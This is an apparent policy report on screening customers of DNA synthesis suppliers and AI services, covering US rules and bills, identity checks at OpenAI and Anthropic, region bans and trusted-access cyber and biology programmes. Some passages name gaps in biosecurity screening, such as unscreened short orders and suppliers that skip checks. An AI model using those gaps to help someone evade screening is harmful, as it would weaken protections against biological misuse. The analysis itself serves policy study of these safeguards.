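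The penalties fall mainly on recipients of federal money. An institution that breaks the rules may lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also links compliance to the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Because these penalties are serious for a university, its biosafety staff will probably want to control DNA purchases more tightly.

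### Reactions to the policy

Even critics of the policy mostly regard it as an improvement. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, gives the views of three American experts. Among them, Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Esvelt expected the policy to make misuse harder but found some key terms vague. He also objected that orders shorter than 50 nucleotides would go unscreened and predicted much extra work for biosafety officers.

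Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks for older machines, so many unrestricted machines will stay in use. Gronvall also noted that people can obtain dangerous pathogens without synthesizing them. Gronvall considers screening necessary but thinks governments should also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural pandemic too.

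The most immediate concern is money. Endy doubted that NIST could afford to do so much work so quickly, and NTI notes that the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". If NIST cannot test the screening tools in time, the government will have to delay the requirements or rely again on companies' assurances. A future administration could also revise the policy, because Congress did not enact it.

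The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Such laboratories carry out an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework*. A supplier that serves both federal grantees and private customers may screen everyone for convenience, but the policy does not require it to. The policy calls for implementation that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but does not specify how.

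This gap matters because a malicious buyer is unlikely to hold a federal research grant. The policy will stop most such buyers only if suppliers apply the same checks to customers it does not cover. Many suppliers could do so, since federal grantees make up most of the US market, but those with only private customers have little reason to.

### The bills in Congress

Two bipartisan bills would extend screening to private customers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the first, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), in January 2026. It would give the Commerce Department one year to require screening by every company that makes synthetic DNA or RNA and sells it to people in the United States. It would also cover makers and resellers of synthesis machines.

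The bill addresses several problems with the earlier rules. The Commerce Department would audit suppliers and test them with simulated malicious orders at random intervals. Because no supplier can see what a customer bought from a competitor, suppliers would share information about possible sequences of concern through a central system designed to protect customers' privacy. The government could sue individual violators for up to $500,000 and companies for up to $750,000.

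It also tries to limit the burden on honest customers. Suppliers could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and would not have to check customers ordering clearly harmless products. A supplier unsure about an order could ask the government for help. A supplier that failed a test would get a grace period to fix the problem.

| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 | S. 3741 (proposed) |
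|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Those by federally funded life sciences researchers | Those by federally funded life sciences researchers | All those by people in the United States |
| Shortest order screened | 200 nucleotides, with a planned change to 50 | 50 nucleotides | Left to the Commerce Department |
| Evidence that screening works | The supplier's own statement | NIST tests of screening tools and suppliers | Audits and random adversarial tests |
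| Main penalty | Compliance is a condition of funding | Loss of federal funding for up to five years | Damages of up to $750,000 |

S. 3741 might not cover companies that buy finished DNA and resell it. Its definition of a DNA supplier covers companies that both make and sell DNA, and it mentions resellers only in connection with machines. NTI wants Congress to cover resellers explicitly, along with sales by US suppliers to foreign customers.

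The other bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced in the House of Representatives on 31 August 2026 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) describes it as a bill to improve the security of DNA and RNA synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce. NTI recommends combining the two bills and passing the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. A narrower bill on NIST's screening standards passed the House in July 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025).

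The industry's support for mandatory screening is unusual. Senator Cotton's office lists endorsements of S. 3741 from the DNA companies Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a June 2026 open letter calling for a legal requirement to screen.

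The support is partly self-interested. Companies that already pay for screening would gain from a law that made their competitors pay too. Aclid, another endorser, sells screening software and would gain customers. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit, among the risks of the current effort. This is a reason to watch how Congress writes the details, but not a strong reason to leave screening voluntary.

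### Rules in other countries

IFP counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that make gene-length DNA, 33% of them in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. Mandatory screening in these three jurisdictions would cover more than two-thirds of suppliers.

*Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape* (Peresson, 2025) reports that the United Kingdom issued screening guidance in 2024. IFP says the government later named mandatory screening a priority. The EU's planned Biotech Act would loosen many rules for the industry but includes DNA screening as a core security measure. New Zealand has also introduced legislation. An international standard for gene synthesis, ISO 20688-2, has a section on biosecurity, but countries and companies vary in how far they use the standard.

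According to IFP, governments had not put mandatory screening into effect as of June 2026. China is especially important because it has the most suppliers. IFP reports that leading Chinese companies have taken significant steps on biosecurity and says further progress will require sustained work with China's government and industry. US purchasing rules might also encourage foreign suppliers to screen, as they encouraged the German company, but only those that want American customers.

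### Costs and price competition

Checking the sequence is now cheap because free tools can screen thousands of nucleotide pairs a second. IFP argues that no company can credibly call this step too expensive. Checking the customer costs more because a person has to look up publications, employers and sanctions lists.

IFP cites a study that found checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so a human check could take 20% of the revenue from a $70 order, while an AI-assisted check would take less than 2%. Each customer is checked once, so the cost per order falls if the customer returns. A small supplier with many new customers might skip the check because of its cost.

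A researcher who uses three suppliers may have to pass three separate checks. Sentinel Bio is supporting work on a shared credential that would let researchers prove their legitimacy once for both DNA companies and AI platforms. This could save time and reveal suspicious behaviour across several suppliers, but an honest researcher who is refused by mistake might then be refused by every company that uses the credential.

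Price competition discourages screening even when screening costs little. A company that screens pays for the checks, but most of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers. If someone misuses DNA the company sold, investigators may be unable to trace it back. A competitor that skips the checks can charge less and deliver sooner. NTI notes that the preamble to NSTM-6 acknowledges this unfair competition.

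Companies may also consider the risk remote. IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so nobody can measure how many attacks screening has prevented. A British cost-benefit analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated that mandatory screening would return £3.50 in avoided pandemic harm for every £1 spent, a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years. Any such estimate depends on a guess about how likely a deliberate pandemic is, so the true return could be much higher or lower.

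IFP gives no figures for how many orders companies flag, how many of those prove harmless or how long a review takes. These figures would measure the delays and lost orders that screening causes for honest researchers. Federal authorities will begin to receive reports of flagged orders under NSTM-6, and they could publish totals without naming customers or suppliers.

The share of the market that companies screen depends on whether one measures DNA synthesis or counts suppliers. By a common estimate, members of the IGSC account for about 80% of global DNA synthesis. That figure describes the typical order and makes voluntary screening look close to complete. But the IGSC's 40 members would be at most a fifth of the roughly 200 suppliers that IFP counts, and this share is more relevant to a malicious buyer, who needs only one careless supplier.

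### The targets for 2030

IFP's guide proposes four targets for 2030. More than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines should screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Screening should remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers. Malicious buyers should be unable to tell which suppliers might let a dangerous order through, which IFP calls "strategic ambiguity".

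The 80% target comes partly from a model that Sentinel Bio built in 2025 with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. The model assigns a probability to each step a malicious buyer might go through. The buyer may give up or attract police attention before ordering. Otherwise, the buyer chooses a supplier, which may not screen orders, or may screen them but miss this one. A supplier that catches the order may report it. A buyer who is still free and determined can try again.

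In the model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% of suppliers achieves almost nothing, because the buyer can still easily find one that does not screen. The benefit grows quickly once coverage exceeds 50% to 60%. IFP chose 80% as an ambitious goal and acknowledges that nothing special happens at that exact figure.

As a simplified example, suppose 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those catch a dangerous order. Then 72% of suppliers would refuse the order and 28% would ship it. A buyer who chose suppliers at random and could keep trying without consequences would eventually succeed. If each refusal had a 50% chance of ending the attempt, because the buyer was arrested or gave up, the buyer's chance of success would be 44%. If only 20% of suppliers screened, it would be 90%.

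The 50% figure is invented, but the calculation shows that even if the field met both numerical targets, public protection would still depend heavily on what happened after a refusal. A supplier that cancels an order without telling anyone protects the public much less than one that reports it to somebody who will investigate.

The calculation also assumes that buyers cannot tell which suppliers screen properly. IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. In cities that introduced it, car theft fell sharply even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars were protected. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. A tracker stays hidden until somebody steals the car, whereas a supplier that screens properly has to ask questions, which can reveal the screening to the buyer.

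Certification could make it harder to conceal which suppliers screen. Grantees need to know which suppliers they may use, but IFP warns that a public list of companies that screen would also help malicious buyers avoid them. This conflict would largely disappear if the law required every supplier to screen, because certification would no longer distinguish companies that screen from those that don't. This is a practical argument for S. 3741 over rules that cover only some buyers.

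The people who set the targets have become less confident in screening. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, welcomed NSTM-6 the day after its release as a big step toward those targets, but wrote that because of technical advances over the previous six months, screening gene-length orders was no longer enough by itself. They remained optimistic about better tools, but said screening might one day become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would put their efforts elsewhere.

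### Lessons for AI services

Voluntary screening by AI services could repeat the pattern of the IGSC, whose members do most of the business but are a minority of companies. If the largest AI developers promised to check high-risk customers, their promise might cover most of the world's AI use while dozens of resellers and smaller services still did no checks. Measures of progress should include the number of businesses that would serve a malicious customer, as well as the share of total traffic that is screened.

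Price competition could make screening even harder to sustain for AI services than for DNA synthesis companies. A $14 customer check costs a fifth of the revenue from a $70 DNA order, but it could take most of the revenue from an AI customer who spends only $20 in total. Services that check everyone carefully would struggle to compete with those that check no one. One remedy is to reserve expensive checks for the few customers who want risky capabilities. Another is for a large buyer or supplier to require screening, as the US government has done with its grantees.

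The test purchases strengthen the case for undercover tests of AI services, because consortium members shipped the DNA despite having a shared protocol. Independent testers could publish overall pass rates without naming the services that failed or describing how they failed. The public could then see whether screening worked, without potential misusers learning which services to try.

Some parts of the DNA system would be difficult for AI services to copy. A DNA company can check an order against a list of sequences, and an industry group has already sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk. Nobody could list every harmful question a user might ask an AI. DNA also takes time to make and deliver, so a person can review a suspicious order without necessarily delaying it much. AI users expect answers within seconds, so human review is practical mainly for applications for special access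 and for patterns that emerge over time.

A manufacturer can build a benchtop DNA synthesizer that will not run without a screener's permission, and tampering with it would take some skill. The developer of an open-weight model has no equivalent way to control its use.

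## Deciding which ordinary customers to check

The 2024 US framework allowed a DNA company to wait until an order matched a dangerous sequence before checking most customers. An AI service with millions of ordinary accounts also has to decide whom to ask for proof of identity, but it has no list of dangerous questions to trigger the check. It can ask everyone, only people whose activity looks suspicious, or anyone who wants a particular product. It can also turn customers away because of where they are or who owns their company.

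### Four ways to choose

Checking everyone makes it harder for a banned user to return, because each account belongs to a known person. Forrester, a consultancy, expects identity checks to help a service connect a user's activity and to deter some hackers, but also expects annoyed users to switch to services that do not ask or to run models themselves. It has not measured any of these effects. Still, most requests carry very little risk, such as a fan's request for a summary of a sports team's strategy, an example from Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*. A service that checked everyone would therefore collect millions of passports to learn something useful about a few people.

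Checking customers only when something triggers a check, such as a software flag, spares most of them. Suppose a hypothetical service has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to people who mean harm, and its software flags 60% of those and 1% of the rest. The service would ask about 100,600 people for identification instead of 10 million. But more than 99% of those asked would be innocent, and the service would miss 400 of the people who meant harm.

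An identity check triggered by suspicious activity also comes late, so it is little use against someone who wants a single dangerous answer. Even a genuine passport doesn't settle the suspicion, because it shows only who the customer is, and the flag concerns what they did with the account. Explaining the triggers in detail would help people avoid them, so honest users often cannot find out why they have to show a passport.

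A check tied to a product is easier to understand. Customers learn about it when they try to use the product, and can decide whether it is worth the trouble. The burden falls on people who want the most capable models, including many developers with harmless plans. The service also has to keep updating which models require a check, because a model that seems risky this year may be ordinary next year. For security and biology work, model developers also ask about a customer's profession and purpose.

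Bans based on country or ownership are mainly meant to keep a technology away from certain governments. They require no judgement about the individual customer, so they are quick to decide and hard to dispute. But they also shut out every honest person in a banned country, and a service may struggle to tell from a sign-up form where somebody lives or who owns a company.

### How OpenAI checks by product

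OpenAI introduced its organisation check in April 2025 as a condition for using some of its advanced models. Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* reported that, under the original terms, an organisation needed a government ID from a supported country, one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and some organisations were not eligible.

The current rules, in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, are broader. OpenAI may require a check before a customer can use certain products, features, models or programmes. Some of these require proof of identity, some proof about the business, and some both. For example, a company that wants to advertise with OpenAI has to verify only the business.

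OpenAI's business check resembles the start of a bank's procedure. The customer gives its legal name, address, official documents and information about its activities or intended use of OpenAI. OpenAI may compare these with company or tax registers and screen the customer for risk. It may also ask for proof that the person applying is authorized to do so. But its list of things for customers to prepare does not include the owners' names.

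Under the current rules, an individual can verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify more may lead to a block. This could be awkward for a freelance developer with five clients. When the check was new, Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that OpenAI would want to tie each developer to a single organisation to make vetting easier. Forrester also thought the check would help OpenAI block developers from hostile countries and protect its models from theft.

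The best feature of OpenAI's scheme is that a customer who is not approved keeps the access they already had. A mistaken refusal may deny a company a new model, but it should not break a product the company has already built. But a refusal is hard to contest. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a result and that it cannot give further details of a decision. In the OpenAI forum thread *Requesting Staff Assistance*, CHENCHAOHSUN described a verification that had locked because of a language mismatch in the software reading the document. The reply was that the system did not allow retries and that support staff could not reset it.

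The same reply said that some advanced models might later become available without verification. If so, the check mainly gives OpenAI time to watch how identified customers use a new model before it gives everyone else access.

OpenAI also checks some users outside this scheme. Its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks people for a government ID to confirm that they are eligible for its services, and makes no exceptions.

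### How Anthropic checks on a trigger

Anthropic began checking the identity of some Claude users in April 2026. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, it may ask for identification when someone uses "certain capabilities", as part of "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and holds the user's ID and selfie. Anthropic can view the records through Persona's system, for instance to review an appeal, but says it does not copy the images.

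That wording would allow a check on almost anyone. Anthropic gave reporters a narrower explanation, which changed over the following months. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported that a spokesperson said in April the checks applied to a small number of cases in which activity suggested fraud or abuse.

Anthropic published a new privacy policy on 8 June, which took effect on 8 July, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026). The policy allows Anthropic to ask users to verify their age or identity "in certain circumstances", which it does not list. Later in June the company presented the check as a way to appeal. Its spokesperson Michael Aciman said the check applied to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates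 privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The Miami Herald pointed out that the policy's wording was broader than this.

The April and June explanations are compatible, since software may flag an account for possible fraud and an identity check may then let the owner dispute the flag. But they create different expectations, because a user who thinks of the check as an appeal will expect a genuine passport to be enough to keep the account. The help page contains no such guarantee, and it has a section for people whose accounts Anthropic banned after verification. According to one version of that page, the possible reasons are repeated violations of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service, creating the account from an unsupported location and being under 18.

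The July policy covers only the consumer plans, which are Free, Pro and Max. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says the changes do not apply to Team and Enterprise plans or to the developer platform, which have separate commercial terms. Anthropic may still check business customers, since its help page also describes a procedure for verifying an organisation, but the page doesn't say which plans the procedure applies to.

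| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When a check happens | Mostly when a customer wants a certain product or model | When activity looks suspicious, and in other cases that Anthropic describes only broadly |
| What an individual shows | Physical government photo ID from a supported country, and a selfie if asked | Physical government photo ID from most countries, and a live selfie if asked |
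| What an organisation provides | Legal name, address, official documents and information about its activities, plus a tax or registration number if asked | Legal name, address and registration number, plus the applicant's photo ID |
| If verification fails | The customer keeps existing access | The user can try again, then ask for help through a form |

Other large providers, including Google and AWS, have relied more on the ordinary log-ins that Ansari described. Google has asked some people for documents to prove their age. In 2025 it began using software to estimate which US account holders were under 18, and adults the software misjudged could correct the mistake with an ID or a selfie. Forrester suggested that Anthropic's move might lead Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to restrict their services further.

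### Customers in, or owned from, certain countries

Anthropic does not allow people to use Claude in China, Russia and other countries missing from its list of supported regions. OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China (Free Malaysia Today, *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, 2025).

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to cover ownership as well as location. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) bars organisations controlled from an unsupported region, wherever they operate, including any that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such regions. A software company in Singapore with a 51% Chinese parent is therefore ineligible, even if all its customers are local. If the parent held 49%, the company might be eligible, as long as the parent did not control it in some other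 way. Banks usually apply a lower threshold of 25% when identifying beneficial owners.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first is that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if its staff object. This is why Anthropic does not judge each company by its conduct, because a well-behaved company could receive the same order. The second is that companies subject to Chinese law might use Claude to improve their own models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This reason is partly commercial, since preventing distillation protects Anthropic from competitors.

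To enforce a rule about ownership, a service needs to know who a customer's owners are. According to its help page, Anthropic asks an organisation for its name, address and registration number, none of which identifies a shareholder. Anthropic could use the number to look up the company in a public register, but Findley and colleagues found that many registers record whatever owners declare about themselves.

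The rule has also caused confusion. On 11 November 2026, Telegram channels and media outlets reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies, including those working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a 'new' Claude AI ban* (2026) explained that the rule was a year old. The list of supported countries had not changed since May, and Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) described most of the changes due on 12 November as clarifications.

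According to Meduza's summary, the rules exclude anyone physically in an unsupported region. They also exclude companies registered there, those companies' employees in other countries, and companies controlled by people or organisations from such regions. The rules don't depend on citizenship, so a Russian citizen who lives in New Zealand and works for a New Zealand employer should be eligible.

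Yet in October several people said they lost their accounts immediately after uploading a Russian passport. One was a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, who had paid for his subscription two days earlier. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) found similar complaints from Georgia and Armenia. Another user appealed without success.

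Chinese citizens reported mixed results. One subscriber said a Chinese passport had passed review but Anthropic later revoked access. Another said they passed a check on 31 October and lost the account after a second one on 12 November. Others kept their accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).

These stories come from social media, where people who passed a check without trouble had little reason to post. Anthropic may also have had evidence that the users left out. It wrote to the user in Georgia that automated systems had found many signs of a policy violation and that staff had reviewed them, but it did not name the violation. Anthropic had not commented publicly when Meduza reported the complaints, and by 12 November it had published no totals for checks or closures, so outsiders cannot tell how common such cases are.

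One possible explanation is that Anthropic treats a passport as evidence of where somebody lives. That would fit Meduza's reports of bans on people who had left Russia but had no residence permit elsewhere. If so, the check relies on the wrong document, because the published rule mentions location and employer, and a passport shows neither. It shows citizenship, which the rule does not mention. Asking for proof of residence would be fairer to emigrants. OpenAI already accepts residence permits as identity documents.

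### What the law requires

The checks at OpenAI and Anthropic are company policy. Anthropic's help page refers to legal obligations but does not name a law that requires it to identify ordinary users.

China's rules on "deep synthesis", which took effect in January 2023, cover services that use AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video. Providers must verify each user's real identity, for example through a mobile phone number, an identity card number or the state's online identity service, and may not let unverified users publish material through the service. A draft of China's later rules on generative AI repeated the identity requirement. The final version, in force since August 2023, left it out, but the deep synthesis rules still applied.

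The Chinese rule comes close to checking everyone. It takes little work for AI services because the state already requires phone companies to register each number to a named person, so a service can rely on a code sent to the user's phone. In a country without such a system, the service would have to collect identity documents itself. Even in China, the check mainly helps the authorities find a user after misuse has occurred.

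In January 2024 the US government proposed a customer identification rule for cloud companies. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), US companies that rent out computing infrastructure would have to verify the identity of foreign customers before opening an account. They would collect:

- the customer's name and address, and the places from which the customer would use the service
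- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses used to reach the account, with dates and times
- for organisations, the names of anyone who owned at least 25% or exercised substantial control

The cloud company would keep these records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account. It would also have to ensure that its foreign resellers ran similar checks. Its written procedures would have to cover customers it could not identify, including when to refuse or close an account and whether the customer could use it under restrictions in the meantime.

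The proposal would exempt US customers, but it requires cloud companies to do "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be a US person, rather than take the customer's word. Companies would therefore have to ask every customer at least some questions, even though the rule is aimed at foreigners.

The proposal would probably not have covered ordinary chatbot users. It defines the regulated service as computing resources on which customers can run software they choose. That includes a server rented to run an open-weight model, but not a chatbot such as Claude. A separate part of the proposal covered reports on the training of large AI models.

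The proposal is not law. AGORA, a database of AI rules, lists it as proposed, based on a text collected in March 2025. The proposal rested on two executive orders, and President Trump revoked one, the Biden administration's order on AI, in January 2025. The other, which Trump signed in January 2021, is the basis for the customer identification rules for cloud companies, so the government could still return to those rules.

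European and US state laws have focused more on protecting children than on identifying customers. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers and on organisations that use AI, but does not require chatbot services to identify their users. Britain's Online Safety Act requires services that publish pornography, including AI-generated pornography, to check that users are adults. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, adds protections when an operator knows that a user is a minor. A service could meet either requirement without learning an adult's name. Some state laws also make identity checks riskier to run. The Miami Herald noted that Illinois, for example, legally protects the kind of facial data that Anthropic may collect.

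Export controls can affect ordinary users much more suddenly. In June 2026 the US government ordered a block on foreign users of Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both models. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to find any internal tools or customer products that called either model, and to consider disabling or rerouting these until they had confirmed that access was lawful. Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July.

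Anthropic published its new privacy policy on 8 June, four days before the order, and told reporters that the policy had nothing to do with its newest models. This makes it less likely that Anthropic was introducing identity checks to make the two models available again, as Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) suggested it might be. But the order gives developers a reason to collect more information about their users. A service that does not know which customers are foreign cannot block only the foreign ones, so it may have to withdraw the model from everyone.

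## Verifying customers who want high-risk access

Customers in a trusted access programme prove their identity, explain their work and accept monitoring in return for more help from a model with dual-use work. An ID check on an ordinary account determines whether someone may use the service at all.

### From a blocked request to an approved account

The public versions of Claude have "conservative cyber safeguards that block most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the German IT blogger Van de Meer describes a coding session in which a classifier labelled something as cyber work, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped answering, and a weaker model, Opus 4.8, took over. Something other than the user's own words may trigger such a block, because the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including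 files and web search results. Van de Meer applied for access and got it the same day. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026), a software security website, was also blocked in the morning and approved in the afternoon.

One customer published the approval letter, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). Approval lifted Anthropic's default block on dual-use work such as basic penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission). Anthropic would still block ransomware, mass data theft and the systems that attackers use to direct hacked computers. The approval covered only one organisation's account and the uses described in the application. Anthropic could narrow or revoke it if the customer's activity went beyond those uses.

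Anthropic can't fully verify a customer's stated purpose when they apply, but staff can later compare it with what the customer does. If a customer who applied to test their own company's payment system starts probing a hospital's systems, staff can see the mismatch, even though the same work might be legitimate for someone else.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three tiers, all of which include Claude Mythos. Until then, its Cyber Verification Program had covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, and a separate scheme, Project Glasswing, gave the more capable Mythos to organisations that secure critical software.

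| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that a reported flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing and imitation of attackers | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit, but an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
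| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews currently take longer | None |

Customers can do everyday tasks, such as reviewing code or fixing known flaws, without the programme. Activities such as extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent remain forbidden in every tier.

A bug bounty hunter, an independent researcher who earns rewards from companies for reporting flaws in their software, can apply for Defense Access from a paid personal plan. She passes Anthropic's usual identity check, describes her security work and accepts the terms. Anthropic does not list a certificate or a record of past discoveries as a condition, although a public bug bounty profile may speed up the review. She can't apply for a higher tier as an individual, even with a strong record.

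Organisations that want Defense Access must attest that their staff log in with more than a password and replace their API keys, the codes that connect software to the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will also require a login method that resists phishing and will no longer accept long-lived keys.

A small penetration testing firm would need Red Team Access. The simplest route is to show one recognised credential in the firm's own name. This could be a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A firm without one has to provide all of the following:

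- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

A firm founded six months ago would fail the first condition, but it could still qualify with one recent CVE credit. It would then need separate approval before using its access for client work, which is most of what such a firm does.

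The security conditions are also stricter. The firm attests that its testers use company accounts and devices it controls, that it restricts outgoing network traffic, and that it runs background checks. Only people on the team named in the application may use the access. If the firm exceeds its limit of 75 users in Anthropic's developer console, every workspace loses the access until the number is back within the limit.

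An in-house red team, a group of employees who attack their own company's systems to find weaknesses, needs different evidence. A bank with such a team, for example, has to show that it runs a serious security programme, perhaps with a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for at least 12 months. It also has to name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It has to show that the team is competent, through certificates, public research or a redacted report of an earlier test. As a critical infrastructure operator, it would also provide its listing in the sector's registry.

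If the bank wanted to test interbank transfer systems with the riskiest techniques, it could apply for Specialized Access. It would have to show that it is authorised to test these systems and explain what it could not do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government, but does not say which agency takes part, what that agency checks or whether it can veto an applicant. The government's involvement could be awkward abroad, since a European grid operator might not want the US government to help decide how it tests its own grid.

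Applicants for one of the two higher tiers who already qualify for a lower tier get the lower tier during the review. Anyone Anthropic refuses can keep using the public models and apply again after seven days. The short wait lets an honest firm that sent the wrong document correct the mistake quickly. It also gives a dishonest applicant many chances to improve a story, so Anthropic's reviewers should read each new application alongside the applicant's earlier ones.

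The programme normally requires Anthropic to retain customers' data to look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's most capable models can use the programme for internal work without data retention. Anthropic is preparing an option that would let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. Most customers of Amazon's Bedrock marketplace cannot join because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags.

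### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026, about two months before Anthropic's. Individuals could pass an automated identity check to reduce refusals, while a limited set of organisations worked with OpenAI on more permissive models. In April OpenAI added tiers, the highest of which gave vetted customers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse security work less often. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the announcement hard to follow.

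At that stage OpenAI presented its programme as more open than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised clear, objective criteria and said it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted this with Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations.

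For individuals, the contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic has since partly reversed. In August, OpenAI introduced two new tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for penetration testing and similar tasks. Individuals can now apply only for Blue, which does not reduce refusals on the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, though OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on its Astra models to Blue customers. An independent researcher with Anthropic's Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2 with adjusted safeguards. The comparison is rough because neither company publishes exactly what each tier permits.

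OpenAI's criteria have also become less objective than the April announcement suggested. OpenAI now considers, among other factors, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a large security company can demonstrate more easily than a hobbyist. However, OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and other support for people who defend essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

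OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures what verification unlocks. A filter around the model may block a request, or the model may refuse it because of its training. Daybreak Blue removes the filter but leaves the model's training unchanged. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. OpenAI tested how often each version completed advanced requests, such as ones about bypassing a login system.

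| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For this kind of request, approval for Red makes an enormous difference while approval for Blue makes almost none, which supports OpenAI's decision to require more evidence for Red. The test left out the routine defensive work that OpenAI designed Blue for, so it does not show that Blue is useless.

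Verification also makes an account worth stealing. OpenAI announced that individual members would need a hardware security key, a small device that holds the login credential and is hard to copy, from 1 September 2026. It later gave existing users until 1 October. Anyone who doesn't comply returns to standard access. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the identity check links a real person to the account when they join, while the key protects the account at each login.

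OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic with people who fail verification. In August 2026 it said that its Daybreak verification did not allow retries or appeals, a rule much like the one for its organisation check. A rule against appeals is hard to defend when the company's own checks can go wrong. On the same page, OpenAI admitted removing Blue access from some individuals after correcting a technical issue in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to apply again, but did not describe the issue or say how many accounts it had affected.

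### Access for biologists

Both companies have been more cautious about biology. OpenAI offers two main routes, and neither accepts a person applying alone. The first reduces restrictions on its general models for organisations doing legitimate biological research. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply. The research must also fit the institution's mission.

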